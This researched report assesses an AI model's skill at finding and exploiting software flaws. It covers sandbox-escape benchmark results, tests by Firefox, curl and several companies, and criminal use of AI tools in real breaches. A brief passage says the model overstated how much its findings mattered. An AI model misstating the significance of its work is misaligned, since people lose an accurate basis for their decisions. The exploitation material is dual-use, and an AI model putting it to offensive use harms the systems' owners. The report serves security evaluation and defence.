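An automated grader, rather than a person or AI model, judged the results. For example, an exploit counted as running its own code only if it gave part of the running program a random name that the grader had just chosen, which JavaScript cannot do. The grader also repeated each test three times with a different memory layout, and 429 submissions failed because they relied on a fixed memory address.

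The table shows how many of the 41 bugs each model took to each stage. In the coached runs, software sent messages to the model, such as a reminder to wrap up when it was running out of turns. Codex is OpenAI's tool for running its models.

| Model and setup | Triggered bug | Control inside sandbox | Control outside sandbox | Ran its own code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
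| Mythos Preview, coached | 38 | 37 | 27 | 16 | $299 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5, coached | 32 | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |

The models differed only moderately at triggering bugs but far more at escaping the sandbox. This is the best outside evidence for Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview stood out mainly at writing exploits. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that he and another expert had once discussed a plan for exploiting one of the bugs and dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out the same plan "cleanly and flawlessly", although nobody had published the technique.

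Other accounts differ on the totals and some details. Mythos Preview succeeded on 21 bugs across its ordinary and coached runs combined, but that counts six tries per bug instead of three. The public leaderboard lists two successes for GPT-5.5, both with Codex. The Decoder described the coaching as occasional human hints, although the coaching was automatic. Brumley wrote on Bugcrowd's website that GPT-5.5 bypassed V8's sandbox about half the time. He probably meant that GPT-5.5 gained control of memory inside the sandbox, because Lee and Brumley report that it got outside on only one or two bugs.

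The experiment had several limits. It did not test whether a model could find a bug, because every model received the patch, and some patches included a test that triggered the bug. Some of the bugs had public write-ups, and Lee and Brumley could not rule out that the models had memorized them. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and sent the transcripts to the researchers, who verified the results.

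ExploitBench only partly answers the objection that Anthropic's Firefox test left out the browser's defences. It tested V8 with V8's own sandbox switched on, as it is in Chrome. But Cheng and colleagues compare the top tier to taking over one browser tab, so an attacker would still have to get past the browser's outer sandbox.

### What did each model cost?

Mythos Preview cost four times as much per run as GPT-5.5 on its own and about twenty times as much as GPT-5.5 with Codex. Running Mythos Preview three times on each of 41 bugs would cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each bug it fully exploited. The same number of runs would cost about $1,200 for GPT-5.5 with Codex, which fully exploited one bug, so the two cost about the same per success.

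That comparison is very rough because it rests on one success by GPT-5.5, and more spending might not have produced many others. Lee and Brumley noticed that the weaker models often got stuck with plenty of turns left, which suggests that they lacked the skill to continue. On the one bug that both models fully exploited, GPT-5.5's successful run cost $17.80, while Mythos Preview succeeded in all three runs at a median cost of $43.

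XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration tests, compared the models on web applications. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) concluded that Mythos Preview was not the best value. Anthropic planned to charge five times as much for it as for Opus, and Ziegler thought it was often better to spend the same money on running GPT-5.5 for much longer. LiveOverflow had made a similar argument for running small models many times.

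### Reading code and attacking a live website

XBOW's main test used open-source web applications with known vulnerabilities. The company ran the vulnerable version of each as a live website and allowed the model 80 actions, such as running a script, to find the flaw. The model passed only if the system confirmed that the model could exploit the flaw.

Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the site's source code. How many more flaws it found depends on how many Opus missed. If Opus had missed 20 of 100 flaws, a 42% reduction would mean that Mythos Preview found about 88 instead of 80. If Opus had missed 60, Mythos Preview would have found about 65 instead of 40.

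Ziegler thought the model's greatest strength was reading source code. But in XBOW's test, the model did worse with only the code than with only the live website, even though every flaw was visible in the code. XBOW sells tests of live websites, so this finding suits its business. It is also plausible, because trying an attack on a live website shows whether it works.

Ziegler found the model's judgement less impressive. It rejected false positives better than many earlier models, but it sometimes rejected real flaws, and it tended to exaggerate how much its findings mattered in practice. XBOW asked the models whether certain scripts were safe to run against a customer's website. Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. It often erred by following the exact wording of the rules and missing their purpose.

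### What companies found in their own tests

Several companies with early access tried the model on real code, but they published less detail about their methods. Cloudflare tried it on about 50 code repositories. Epoch AI reports that Cloudflare, like the curl developers, noticed that few of the findings were false. Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks both saw the model combine minor bugs into a serious exploit, which helped them decide which minor bugs to fix.

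The security company Tenable had a worse experience. Its *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that, in more than 500 hours of testing, the model's findings were "noisy and required heavy validation" and differed between runs. Tenable also estimated that using the model as a continuous scanner would cost about $41,700 a month per full-time employee, or $500,000 a year.

The difference may have to do with the scaffold. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview reports fewer false positives partly because it can write an exploit to check whether a flaw is real. That only helps if the scaffold lets the model run the software. The companies may also have counted different things as noise, since one team might want to hear about a harmless bug that another considers a waste of time.

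Palo Alto Networks said that advanced models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. This estimate covered several models, including some of OpenAI's, so it shows little about Mythos Preview in particular. It also measures effort rather than the number of confirmed flaws.

Calif, whose staff had coached Opus through the FreeBSD exploit, used Mythos Preview to help develop an exploit on Apple's M5 chip. The exploit shows what a specialist security company can do with Mythos Preview, but it does not test Anthropic's claim that amateurs could use the model to write exploits.

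### Firefox

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, up from the usual 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* credited an early version of Mythos Preview with finding 271 of the flaws fixed in Firefox 150.

The model's real share of the April fixes was somewhat larger. People outside Mozilla reported 41 of the other bugs, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself. Mozilla attributed roughly a third of those 111 to Mythos Preview, a third to other AI models and a third to other methods, such as fuzzing. That would bring Mythos Preview's total to about 308, or 73% of the month's fixes.

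The number of CVEs was far lower than the number of bugs because Mozilla groups the bugs it finds internally. In Firefox 150, it put 316 of them under three CVE numbers. This is another reason the small number of CVEs credited to Anthropic in April was weak evidence against the model.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. To judge how dangerous a bug is, Mozilla usually looks at the kind of memory error and assumes that a determined attacker could probably use it, rather than writing an exploit to check. This is sensible for deciding what to fix, but it means nobody has shown that all 180 flaws were exploitable.

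Some of the bugs Mozilla published let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. When the model looked for these, Mozilla let it change the Firefox code that runs inside the sandbox, to imitate an attacker who had already taken over the web page's process.

Mozilla normally keeps its bug reports private for months, but it published twelve early so that others could examine them. One was about a table cell that stretches to the bottom of its table. The model added more than 65,535 rows, the largest number a 16-bit field can hold, and the number overflowed. Fuzzers had missed the bug for years. Critics had complained that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for what the model found, and reports like this one let outsiders check some of it.

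Mozilla also said that it had not seen any bugs "that couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher", which supports the skeptics who doubted that the model had discovered a new kind of flaw. But such researchers had not found these 271 bugs, and Mozilla considered the model "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers, who are scarce and work slowly.

It is harder to tell how much of the increase was due to the new model. Mozilla had built a scaffold that could run test cases and search many files at once. Mozilla first used it with Opus 4.6, which also found many previously unknown vulnerabilities, and then switched to Mythos Preview. Mozilla says better models improve every part of the process, but it did not publish a comparison of the two models on the same code with the same budget.

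Epoch AI raised the same problem for the industry as a whole. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of high- and critical-severity CVEs was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing had also given its partners a lot of money to search for flaws, so earlier models might have found many of the same ones if companies had spent as much using them.

### curl

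By contrast, Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the model's first scan of curl found a single low-severity problem. When he first reported this in May, he called the launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt" and wrote that he saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws than the tools curl had already used.

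Anthropic had offered the curl project access to the model through the Linux Foundation, but the project never received it. Someone else ran the scan and sent Stenberg a report on 6 May. SecurityWeek noted that he had never used the model himself. He did not ask how many tokens the scan used, so there is no way to compare its cost with that of other searches.

The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team spent several hours on them and accepted one. Of the other four, three were false positives, because curl's documentation already described the behaviour, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that the model had not classed as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among those. The model was good at finding bugs in curl but poor at judging which ones were security problems. This fits the earlier evidence that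 Claude models rate flaws too severely.

Stenberg wrote that AI tools were all much better at finding flaws than traditional code scanners, and that developers who did not use them were leaving flaws for attackers to find. Before the May report, tools including AISLE's and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months, probably a dozen or more of them for vulnerabilities.

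He acknowledged that this was not an even comparison, since the easier bugs were still there when the earlier tools ran. Epoch AI suggested that those tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. But curl still had many vulnerabilities. By late May the team had confirmed twelve for its next release, probably including the one from Mythos Preview, and by November it had confirmed 81 for the year. Some may have been in code written after the scan, but probably not all.

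The scan therefore seems to have missed a lot. Either Mythos Preview was not much better than the tools other researchers were using, or the person who ran the scan did not search very thoroughly. One scan isn't enough to tell which, so Stenberg had good reason to be unimpressed but not enough evidence to dismiss the model.

Curl later got similar results from a free Anthropic scanning service, which it joined in October. Anthropic does not seem to say which model the service uses. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes 45 reported vulnerabilities. The team accepted five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs and one was completely wrong. The team had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, which lowered the number it accepted. Even so, most of the reports identified real defects but overstated their importance.

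### Why Firefox and curl differed

| | Firefox | curl |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Many millions of lines | About 178,000 lines |
| What an attacker can usually control | Web pages, including programs that run in the browser | Data that a server sends |
| Earlier AI scanning | Opus 4.6, since February | Several tools over 8 to 10 months |
| Search with Mythos Preview | Many automated searches that ran test cases | One initial scan, with findings checked by reading the code |
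| Vulnerabilities | 271 | 1 |
| Severity | 180 high, 80 moderate, 11 low | Low |

Code size explains much of the difference between the 271 flaws found in Firefox and the one found in curl. If Firefox had 20 million lines of code, 271 flaws would be about 1.4 per 100,000 lines, compared with about 0.6 per 100,000 for curl. The real gap is probably wider because Mozilla used the model on only selected parts of Firefox, but it is still far smaller than 271 to one.

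An attacker also has much more control over what Firefox does than over what curl does. Any website can send Firefox a program to run, and that program can create and delete objects in whatever order might trigger a bug. A malicious server can send curl strange data in any of two dozen protocols, but it usually can't make curl run a program.

The two projects also tend to have different kinds of flaws. Mozilla mostly looked for memory errors, which Anthropic's method finds most reliably. The May scan found no memory-safety vulnerabilities in curl, and Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented only 14 of the 81 flaws his team confirmed in 2026. Most of the others were probably mistakes in curl's logic, which are harder to confirm.

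The severity ratings are even harder to compare. Stenberg notes that curl had not published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023, whether people or tools were searching. A low rating is therefore normal for curl. Mozilla, however, rates many memory errors as high severity without checking whether anyone could exploit them.

Earlier AI scanning probably mattered too, but it is hard to say how much. Both projects had already used other models, and Mozilla still found hundreds of flaws after switching to Mythos Preview. A fairer test would give several models the same budget and the same old version of curl, then check which of the now-known vulnerabilities each one found. When a reader suggested trying Mythos Preview on an older version, Stenberg said he would leave that comparison to others because he mostly cared about improving curl.

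## Is finding vulnerabilities what limits attackers and defenders?

Mythos Preview could be as good as Anthropic says and still change security very little. Many practitioners argue that defenders already know of more flaws than they can fix, and that criminals do well enough without new ones. Events up to December 2026 mostly support this for ordinary crime. But the argument has little bearing on exploit writing, which was a bigger obstacle for attackers than finding flaws in at least one major case.

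### Why flaws stay unfixed

In April, Hutchins and David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, doubted that better bug-finding would do much for defenders, but for nearly opposite reasons. According to Red Hot Cyber, Hutchins thought people had the tools to find flaws but lacked the incentive to look. Searching code costs money even when an AI does it, so he expected little to change until somebody paid for the work. Lindner thought defenders were already finding plenty. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, quotes him as saying that security teams find flaws every day and "have a pile of them that we just don't fix".

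Lindner's argument, with a step that others supplied, runs roughly as follows:

1. Organisations already know about more flaws than they fix.
2. For every new report, people have to check the flaw, decide how urgent it is and repair it without breaking anything else.
3. Mythos Preview produces reports much faster than organisations can do that work.
4. Therefore, the model mostly makes the backlog longer.

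Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) quotes an unnamed vulnerability researcher with early access to the model, who said AI had been finding "more bugs than we know what to do with" for months if not years. The researcher said the hard part was validating, prioritising and fixing them. Tal Kollender, who runs the security company Remedio, likewise told Mashable that the industry has no "finding" problem.

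Hutchins and Lindner were probably talking about different flaws. Hutchins says nobody has a reason to look for flaws, which would suggest too few reports, while Lindner described too many. A company's backlog consists largely of known problems in the software it runs. The OpenBSD crash bug sat for 27 years in free software that no single company had much reason to search. Cheap AI searches would help find neglected flaws like that one, but they would also add to the backlog Lindner described.

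Lindner's evidence for a backlog was weak. He pointed out that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were unpatched, but Anthropic had only just found them. In August, Garrity counted about ten reported flaws awaiting a fix for every one that maintainers had fixed, which is better evidence.

Maintainers first have to write a patch, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it, so there are two backlogs. The wait for installation is riskier, because by then attackers can study the patch. FBI, CISA, NSA and NCSC-UK's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), an October advisory, shows how long the second backlog can last. The hackers it describes guess common passwords across many accounts and exploit old vulnerabilities. The eight CVEs it lists have identifiers dated from 2014 to 2023.

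However, people can increase the amount of repair work they do. Mozilla repaired 423 security bugs in a month when it decided to. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security and trust officer, told Reuters that Mythos Preview helps experienced staff cut false positives and concentrate on the most pressing risks. The model therefore speeds up some of the checking as well as the searching. This helps a company with paid engineers much more than an open-source project maintained by a few volunteers.

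### Why criminals might not bother

Skeptics also argue that criminals use whatever is cheap and works, which already includes phishing, stolen passwords and tools sold by other criminals. If so, a model that finds new flaws removes an obstacle that few criminals faced.

Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cybersecurity official now at the security company Halcyon, told Reuters, "Our adversaries have gotten really good without AI." She said ransomware attacks now take less than an hour and most threats still don't involve AI. Lindner said fixing software does nothing to stop someone who phones an employee and pretends to be from the IT department.

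This describes most crime today well, but it is a less reliable forecast. Criminals who take the easiest route will switch to exploits if exploits become easier than phishing. If one group uses a model to build a better attack tool and rents it out, its customers benefit without having to learn anything about AI. Spies differ from these criminals because they often need to get into one particular organisation and can't move on to an easier victim.

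### Hutchins on "machine speed"

Security companies have been telling customers that AI lets attackers move at "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them. In his September essay, Hutchins rejected both claims. Attackers had automated their work for decades, he wrote, and his examples besides WannaCry are striking:

- In 1988 the Morris Worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, infected about 10% of the internet in under 24 hours.
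- In 2003 the number of machines infected with SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine becomes a million in under three minutes, if there are that many to infect.
- Emotet had infected 1.6 million systems by the time of its takedown in January 2021. It needed no software flaw to spread, because it stole people's email and sent convincing replies to their contacts.

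By comparison, language models are slow. Hutchins writes that WannaCry could infect hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".

He also argued that most criminals were not adopting generative AI, "at least not yet". They want tools that are cheap, easy to maintain and good enough, and they can usually buy them as a service. He thought news coverage gave the opposite impression because every attack involving AI makes headlines while ordinary phishing doesn't. His example was PromptLock, a university research project never used in a real attack, which the press called the first AI-powered ransomware.

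The worms show that fast attacks are not new, but somebody had to build each worm before it could spread. Microsoft had patched the flaw behind SQL Slammer six months before the worm appeared, and the one behind WannaCry two months before. WannaCry also relied on an exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. A model that writes exploits could shorten the time it takes to build an attack, and Hutchins's examples show very little about that stage.

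Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the security blog flyingpenguin, agreed with Hutchins's advice but not with his use of evidence. Ottenheimer's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* endorses the basic defences in the essay, none of which requires AI, such as dividing a network into segments, changing credentials regularly and automatically isolating infected machines.

Ottenheimer accused Hutchins of picking convenient numbers from the security company CrowdStrike. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* reports that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first compromised machine to another (the "breakout time"), and 27 seconds in the fastest case. CrowdStrike also reported that attackers using AI had increased their operations by 89% in a year. Hutchins accepted the times but not the 89%, although both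 came from CrowdStrike.

It can be consistent to accept CrowdStrike's figure for how fast intrusions happen but doubt its figure for the rise in attacks using AI. CrowdStrike can time an intrusion from its logs, but it usually has to infer whether the intruder used AI. The 89% rise also doesn't show that such attacks are common, because the starting number could have been very small.

Ottenheimer's examples of real attacks are more of a problem for Hutchins. In June, the research group OALABS published the session logs of an amateur in Addis Ababa who had used Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex to breach at least fourteen companies, with instructions as simple as "recon this". The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes criminals who used Claude Code to help run a system that scanned millions of targets and stole credentials. The system made more than 900 successful attacks using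 a flaw that was already public. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10147* describes a financially motivated group that used AI agents to refine exploits and automate its work after breaking in.

A few cases can't refute a claim about most criminals, and some criminals share Hutchins's doubts. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found that criminal forums discussed AI a lot but that many of the claims there were unconfirmed. Still, "not adopting" was too sweeping a heading for September 2026. Neither the amateur nor the Bissa operation needed Mythos Preview, which supports Hutchins's view that a lack of the model's bug-finding skill was not what held most criminals back.

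Even the low end of the essay's cost estimate, $8,000 per takeover of the AI Security Institute's simulated network, looks too high. Crosley, in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, started from a price of about $85 for a run by Opus 4.6. At five times the price per token, a similar run by Mythos Preview would cost about $425, or roughly $1,400 per success if three in ten succeed. This assumes that both models use about the same number of tokens, though Opus never finished the attack. But the lower estimate makes hiring people look much less attractive. Ottenheimer noted the simpler problem that criminals couldn't buy access to Mythos Preview at any price, which undermines the comparison.

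### How much skill does it take?

Khlaaf told Mashable that an attack is "not as simple as asking a model 'hack this system'". She said Anthropic's technical post showed that using the model took expertise, but that the company played this down in its marketing.

People who had used the model also said that results depend on the user's skill. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), XBOW's Albert Ziegler called a model "a brain without a body" that works best with a person of matching skill. Grieco compared a new user of Mythos Preview to someone who has only ridden a bike and gets into a Formula One car, who might get it to go straight but won't set a good lap time.

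Anthropic's best reply is its report that engineers without security training used Mythos Preview to get an exploit overnight. Experts had probably built the tools those engineers used, but once someone has built good tools, anyone with a copy can use them. Nick Adam of the financial company State Street expected this barrier to fall "pretty quickly". The early-access researcher also told Reuters that Mythos Preview could find more with a weaker prompt than earlier models needed.

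RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* gives more direct evidence. Participants in RAND's research struggled with the harder hacking puzzles even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. RAND now says that people with no cyber expertise can solve all of these puzzles in under an hour if they can install Claude Code. It also acknowledges that such puzzles leave out defenders, who have AI too. Together with the case of the amateur in Addis Ababa, this suggests that Khlaaf was right that the best results in April required expertise, but that this requirement won't keep amateurs out for long.

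Lee Klarich, chief product officer at Palo Alto Networks, told Axios that attackers won't face the same learning curve as defenders because their job already requires knowing how to exploit software.

### What cheaper searches and faster exploits change

Hutchins's argument about incentives depends on what a search costs. Suppose a search has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that somebody would pay $5,000 for. The search is worth $500 on average, so nobody would spend $20,000 on it, but many people would spend $50.

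Some vulnerabilities have become cheap to find. Cyber Security News reports that Adam Kues, a researcher at Searchlight Cyber, used an AI model to find a flaw in WordPress for about $25. The flaw let anyone on the internet take over a standard installation without an account. WordPress runs roughly 43% of all websites.

The $25 presumably doesn't include Kues's time. Searchlight Cyber says he still had to know where to look, direct the model, check its results and report the flaw responsibly. Hutchins is therefore right that someone still has to pay for the work, but the same budget now covers many more searches.

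The writer Drew Breunig thinks this creates a spending race. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, quotes his argument that defenders must spend more tokens looking for exploits than attackers will spend using them. Users of open-source software could share the bill, but each could also wait for somebody else to pay, which is roughly the problem Hutchins described. Anthropic's usage credits for Project Glasswing help, but only while Anthropic keeps giving them out.

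Finding vulnerabilities more cheaply doesn't shorten the time people take to install patches, and faster exploit writing makes that delay more dangerous. Suppose attackers need 14 days to turn a patch into an exploit. A company that installs patches after 30 days is exposed for 16 days, and one that installs them after 10 days isn't exposed at all. If the exploit takes one day instead, the first company is exposed for 29 days, and the second, which used to patch in time, is exposed for nine.

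Mythos Preview's exploits for patched Firefox flaws showed in June that this is possible in the laboratory. According to Crosley, Anthropic reported in September that a researcher had used GLM-5.3-Flash, a much cheaper model, to turn the public details of a Chrome fix into a working exploit chain.

It also means the two halves of the objection can't be judged separately. Whenever a defender finds and fixes a flaw, attackers get another patch to study. If users install patches slowly, finding more flaws could make those users less safe for a while, even though the software is improving.

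### The zero-day that Google caught

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, reported the first known case of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit for a real campaign. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing systems. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale. Google told the tool's maker, which issued a patch, and the criminals' own mistakes had probably hindered the plan too.

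Google had "high confidence" that the attackers had used AI. According to IANS Research's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit in Active Campaign* (2026), the clues included comments that explained too much and a severity score that the model had made up.

The case shows that criminals have some use for new flaws. But the exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password, so the criminals still needed stolen credentials, which the flaw would have made more useful. The criminals probably didn't have Mythos Preview.

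### The PHP flaws

The PHP flaws of October were a much bigger test. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language. Security researchers had found two critical flaws in it during audits with OpenAI and Google models. Together, the flaws, soon known as PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run code on a server.

Patches came out on 21 October. A day later, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked. In *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026), dozens of experts argued that most published exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

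The first confirmed successes were on decoy servers, which researchers set up to attract attacks. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October, Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 cases in which attackers gained the ability to run commands on his decoys, which he had deliberately made easy to attack. Another group's sensors had received more than 50,000 attack requests. Two security companies had toned down their earlier alarm. Palo Alto Networks said it could not confirm that a break-in at a European government agency had involved the flaws, and Sophos said the expected wave of mass attacks had not come.

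Victims emerged a few days later. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, described a suspected Chinese campaign that the Israeli security company Dream had uncovered. The attacker started with about 19,000 firewalls whose management pages were reachable from the internet, narrowed them down to 240 in four countries, and broke into 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October. On 22 of them, the attacker only left a way to get back in. The other two appeared to belong to a US government-affiliated organisation, and the attacker also stole credentials from them.

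The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes signs of AI assistance in an attack on 25 machines. The attacker had installed Claude Code and set up a hacking tool to use models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, and the style of nearly 40 scripts suggested that AI had helped write them. None of this shows that the attacker used a Mythos model. The PHP flaws weren't enough to take full control of the firewalls, so the attacker also used a Linux flaw that had been public since May. Slow patching was therefore part of the problem here too.

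Both sides can find support in this. AI-assisted researchers found flaws in software that much of the web depends on, but the disaster many people feared did not happen that month. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

Attackers had a vulnerability and unpatched servers to use it on, but they lacked an exploit that worked reliably on ordinary servers, whose settings vary. Dan Guido, who runs the security company Trail of Bits, said his company had written one that worked on several standard setups, but the company did not release it. Mythos Preview's clearest advantage in outside tests was in writing exploits. If criminals had a model that good without its safeguards, the next flaw like this could do more damage, even if AI never found another vulnerability.

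### Are attacks starting sooner?

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first exploitation attempts came on 17 October, four days before the fix. Someone must have known about the flaws early, either through a leak or by finding them independently. The firewall break-ins began about two days after the patch.

These intervals are short, but not unusually so. Attackers began scanning for Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java library, within hours of its disclosure in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out. Log4Shell was very easy to exploit, though. Developing a customised exploit in two days is more impressive for a flaw as awkward as PHP2Shell, but the attacker seems to have been skilled and well prepared, and it is unclear how much of the work the AI tools did.

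CrowdStrike's 29-minute average can't settle the question either, because it measures how quickly intruders move after they get in, not how soon they attack after a disclosure. TechRadar reports that intruders were 65% faster than a year before, which implies an earlier average of about 48 minutes, but CrowdStrike published these figures before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

An average time from disclosure to the first attack wouldn't be ideal evidence anyway, because failed attempts and easy flaws would pull it down. Showing the effect of Mythos-class models would require comparing how long attackers took to build working exploits for similarly difficult flaws before and after they had access to such models. It would also require knowing which models the attackers used, and attackers rarely leave as many traces as the one Dream found.

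## How did the security industry divide, and why?

The best-known critics mostly disputed how much Mythos Preview's skill would matter in practice. Few of them thought it was no better than earlier models. People on every side had something to sell, which is a good reason to check their claims but doesn't show they were wrong. Several refined their views between April and December 2026, but hardly anyone changed sides.

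### What each side believed

Many people accepted Anthropic's technical claims about Mythos Preview but rejected the alarm. They do not fit neatly into the division between "hype merchants" and sceptics that Lusthaus (2026), who studies cybercrime, used in late April to describe the wider debate about AI.

Davi Ottenheimer, who runs the security consultancy flyingpenguin, came closest to rejecting the capability itself. Cyber Daily's *Outsiders are already accessing Anthropic’s new AI model* (2026) quotes him calling the supposed step change "little more than a rounding error". He complained that the system card gave no count of zero-days and never used the word "thousands" for vulnerabilities, but Anthropic had claimed thousands of vulnerabilities in its announcement and technical post instead.

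In June, *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing* (Ottenheimer, 2026) advised company boards not to pay extra for the model or rely on it until an independent party had verified Anthropic's claims. Ottenheimer's best evidence concerned the FreeBSD and OpenBSD bugs. MIT had fixed the FreeBSD mistake in its own copy of the same code in 2007, but FreeBSD imported an unfixed copy the next year. Ottenheimer concluded that the model had recalled the old fix from its training data. That is possible, but outsiders can't confirm it, and it wouldn't explain how the model wrote the exploit.

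Ottenheimer also cited Niels Provos, who wrote the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998. Provos found the bug again using his own scaffold with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1, an open-weight model. He knew what he was looking for, but his scaffold reportedly found new zero-days too.

Ottenheimer was less careful with numbers. He compared 75 fixes with 23,019 findings, although Anthropic had reported only about 1,600 flaws to maintainers by then. He wrote that people had checked just 8% of the findings, but they had checked 28% of those the model rated high or critical. He counted Mozilla's 271 flaws as "roughly three", the number of CVEs Mozilla had grouped them under. He wrote that nothing was reproducible, although Anthropic had published two Linux exploits in full.

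Isaac Evans, the founder of Semgrep, accepted much more. In Semgrep's *Mythos* (2026) he called the model a significant advance, mainly in writing exploits, and was glad that Anthropic had restricted it. He told people who said humans could have found the same bugs that humans hadn't found them. But in May he told Reuters that there was "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers", and that what was known about how the model's skills would work in the field did not justify the response.

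These statements are compatible because Evans believed the test results but not the forecasts that officials drew from them. He still expected the trend to favour attackers and thought defenders would have to spend more.

Michał Zalewski, who wrote the widely used fuzzer AFL, took a similar position in Security Cryptography Whatever's *Facing the Vulnpocalypse with lcamtuf* (2026). He called the technology real and told security people to use it, but he thinks his own profession has long exaggerated the importance of finding vulnerabilities, partly because the field began with that work. He argued that most companies don't get breached through zero-days, so five times as many zero-days would not change much. In his view, Bitcoin did more to change corporate security, because it let criminals collect far larger ransoms than they could move through Western Union.

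Evans and Zalewski disagreed about who gains. Zalewski thought the makers of browsers and operating systems could restore the balance by running the same tools on their own code. Evans thought this depended on whether different models find the same flaws, since an attacker needs only one that the defenders missed. The encryption library OpenSSL provides a little evidence. Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, says OpenSSL's April release credited AISLE with five flaws and Anthropic with one of those five. This shows that overlap can happen, but the other four flaws don't show how common it is, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how thoroughly it searched.

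Other security practitioners also accepted the advance without panicking. In May the grugq, a well-known security researcher, wrote, "Enough with the big bug burn panic." TrustedSec wrote in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* that "Mythos matters", but expected the industry to adapt as it had to payment card fraud, where chip-and-PIN cards made the old attacks less profitable. This is reassuring about the long run, but such changes can take years.

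Doug Britton of RunSafe Security was among those who thought the alarm was justified. He told Cyber Daily that this was a "watershed moment" and that AI was finding flaws faster than organisations could fix them. Tsai's *Mythos and Glasswing* quotes the security analyst Rich Mogull, who would have liked to play down the announcements but considered them "very big deals".

Steve Gibson, who presents the podcast Security Now!, rejected the idea that Mythos was all hype. In *Yes. Exactly* (2026), he told listeners that a "tsunami is very likely coming". He presented a joint report on how companies should prepare as proof that the profession agreed with him. Bruce Schneier and Google's security chief were among the many people who wrote it.

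The report was weaker support than Gibson suggested. Schneier had helped write it and had also called Anthropic's announcement a publicity play, so putting one's name to the report didn't mean endorsing Anthropic's evidence. Jericho, a veteran of vulnerability tracking, ridiculed the report's statement that the time to exploitation had fallen to minutes (*Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About*, 2026). Jericho thought this figure almost certainly came from the Zeroday Clock, a project whose method had at least one serious flaw.

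Gibson also compared the situation to the year 2000, when computers kept working because people had spent years fixing their date problems. But if nothing bad happens, people can credit the preparation whether or not the danger was real. A better test would be what happened to organisations that didn't prepare.

The table summarises the main positions. "None evident" means that the person's public statements don't suggest any.

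| Speaker | Accepted | Disputed | Access to Mythos Preview | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottenheimer | AI can flag flaws cheaply | That this model was a real step up | None evident | Runs a security consultancy |
| Hutchins | Probably some advance | Its size, and its effect on most crime | None as of May | Works for Expel, which monitors networks |
| Beaumont | The OpenBSD crash was real | That the flaws found so far mattered much | None evident | None evident |
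| Stenberg | AI tools beat older code scanners | That this one was much better than other AI tools | Promised, never received; saw a report | Has endorsed AISLE's tool |
| Fort | Stronger in general and at exploits | That it was a step change at finding flaws | None evident | Founder of AISLE, a competitor |
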